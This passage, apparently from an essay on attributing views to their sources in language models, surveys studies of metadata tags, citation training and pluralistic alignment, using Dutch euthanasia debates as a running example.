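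However, some details suggest that the model uses the address more as a hint about style and quality than as a record of authorship. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved performance on general-knowledge questions, although no document in the training data came from it. Replacing the real addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well in training, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues wanted faster training and didn't test whether the model could identify where it had learned something. The last phase of training also makes this harder, since it trains the model to work without a source.

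Labels can make a model worse at recognising sources for itself. Rei Higuchi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages, with and without labels that identified the grammar behind each text. The labels helped when a later prompt was long enough for the model to work out which grammar it came from. With short prompts, the models trained on labels did worse, apparently because they had come to rely on the labels. The same problem could arise with a one-line question about euthanasia, which rarely specifies a tradition.

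In older work on trust, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave people made-up names and trained models on definitions that said who each name stood for, along with questions and answers about those people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the models on definitions of new names, without any questions. Afterwards, the models answered questions about a new name better if its definition had carried the reliable string. The models had learned which string was reliable and absorbed more from text that carried it.

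Learning to trust some sources more than others makes sense for facts, where one source can be more accurate than another. With norms, it could produce a priority rule that nobody chose. If Dutch newspapers usually agree with Dutch law and usually disagree with the Catechism, a model trained on them might treat the Catechism as unreliable and stop repeating its teachings. The experiment used invented names and short definitions, so we can only guess whether anything like this happens with religious or legal texts.

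Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues came closer to a real source tag in 2024. They gave each training document an identifier, trained a model to associate it with the document's content, and then taught the model to cite the identifier in its answers. On synthetic data the model could often cite correctly, but only when the researchers presented the same facts in varied forms during training. A citation that the model produces from memory is also harder to check than one that a program copies from a database. For N1, a store that returns article 2 of the 2002 act is still the safer choice.

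### Several views in one answer

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to represent more than one view.

- An Overton pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people find acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
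- A distributional model gives different answers as often as a given population would.

None of these approaches guarantees a source tag. Asked whether a Dutch doctor may end a life on request, an Overton model might answer that some people accept this and others consider it murder, which covers the main views without attributing either. A steerable model will argue the Catholic case when asked, but if someone copies the answer into an email without the prompt, it reads as the model's own verdict. In about 87 of 100 conversations, a distributional model based on the 2018 Dutch survey would allow euthanasia in some circumstances, and in about 8 it would reject it entirely. Each user would see only one of those answers, not the disagreement across conversations.

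OpenAI's current rules combine the Overton and steerable approaches. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he explicitly asks for a partisan view. Infobae explains that the model must not infer this request from what it thinks he wants to hear. The rule preserves provenance fairly well, because a user who gets one perspective has chosen it and knows which one it is. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

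Tests suggest that models cover less than the full range of views. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own opinions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and counted the share of viewpoints that an answer represented well. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. An answer of readable length probably can't reach 1 on a question with many viewpoints, but answers could clearly score higher than these did. An answer can also score well without naming the source of a view. For example, a Catholic might feel well represented by an answer that gives her argument without mentioning her Church.

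To test steering, Kai Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer as members of 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities would. The best models were right about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. When a model gives the wrong community's answer, it attributes one group's view to another, which is worse for a tagged store than leaving the view out.

In 2024, Nicole Meister and colleagues asked language models to reproduce the opinions of particular groups, either by answering many times as members of the group or by stating what share of the group would give each answer. The models were more accurate when they stated the shares. A designer who wants to represent Dutch Catholics would therefore do better to ask a model what proportion of them would allow something than to have it answer as a hundred Dutch Catholics. Looking up the survey would be better still.

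Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether models keep a view separate from their own assessment of it. They put 13,000 questions to 24 models. In some of the questions, a speaker says that he believes something and then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the false belief instead of reporting it. When the false belief belonged to a third person, the newer models were right 95% of the time.

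That last figure is encouraging for tagged norms, since "the Vatican teaches that p" is also a report about a third party. But the false beliefs in the test were about facts, which a model can check against what it has learned. A user who says "my church forbids this" is speaking partly for himself, so the weaker result may apply, and the model may correct him when he wanted it to accept the report and reason from it.

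Some designers use a separate model for each view. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues train small models on text from different communities and connect them to a large one. For a steerable answer, which reflects a requested view, the large model picks the community that fits the request. For an Overton answer, which covers a range of views, every community's model writes a comment and the large model combines the comments into one response. A program can track which model wrote each comment until they are combined, but merging them can lose that information. The program could instead print each comment under the name of its community and let the large model write only an introduction. The program would then supply a label such as "Catholic", but the content under it would still depend on which Catholic texts somebody chose for training.
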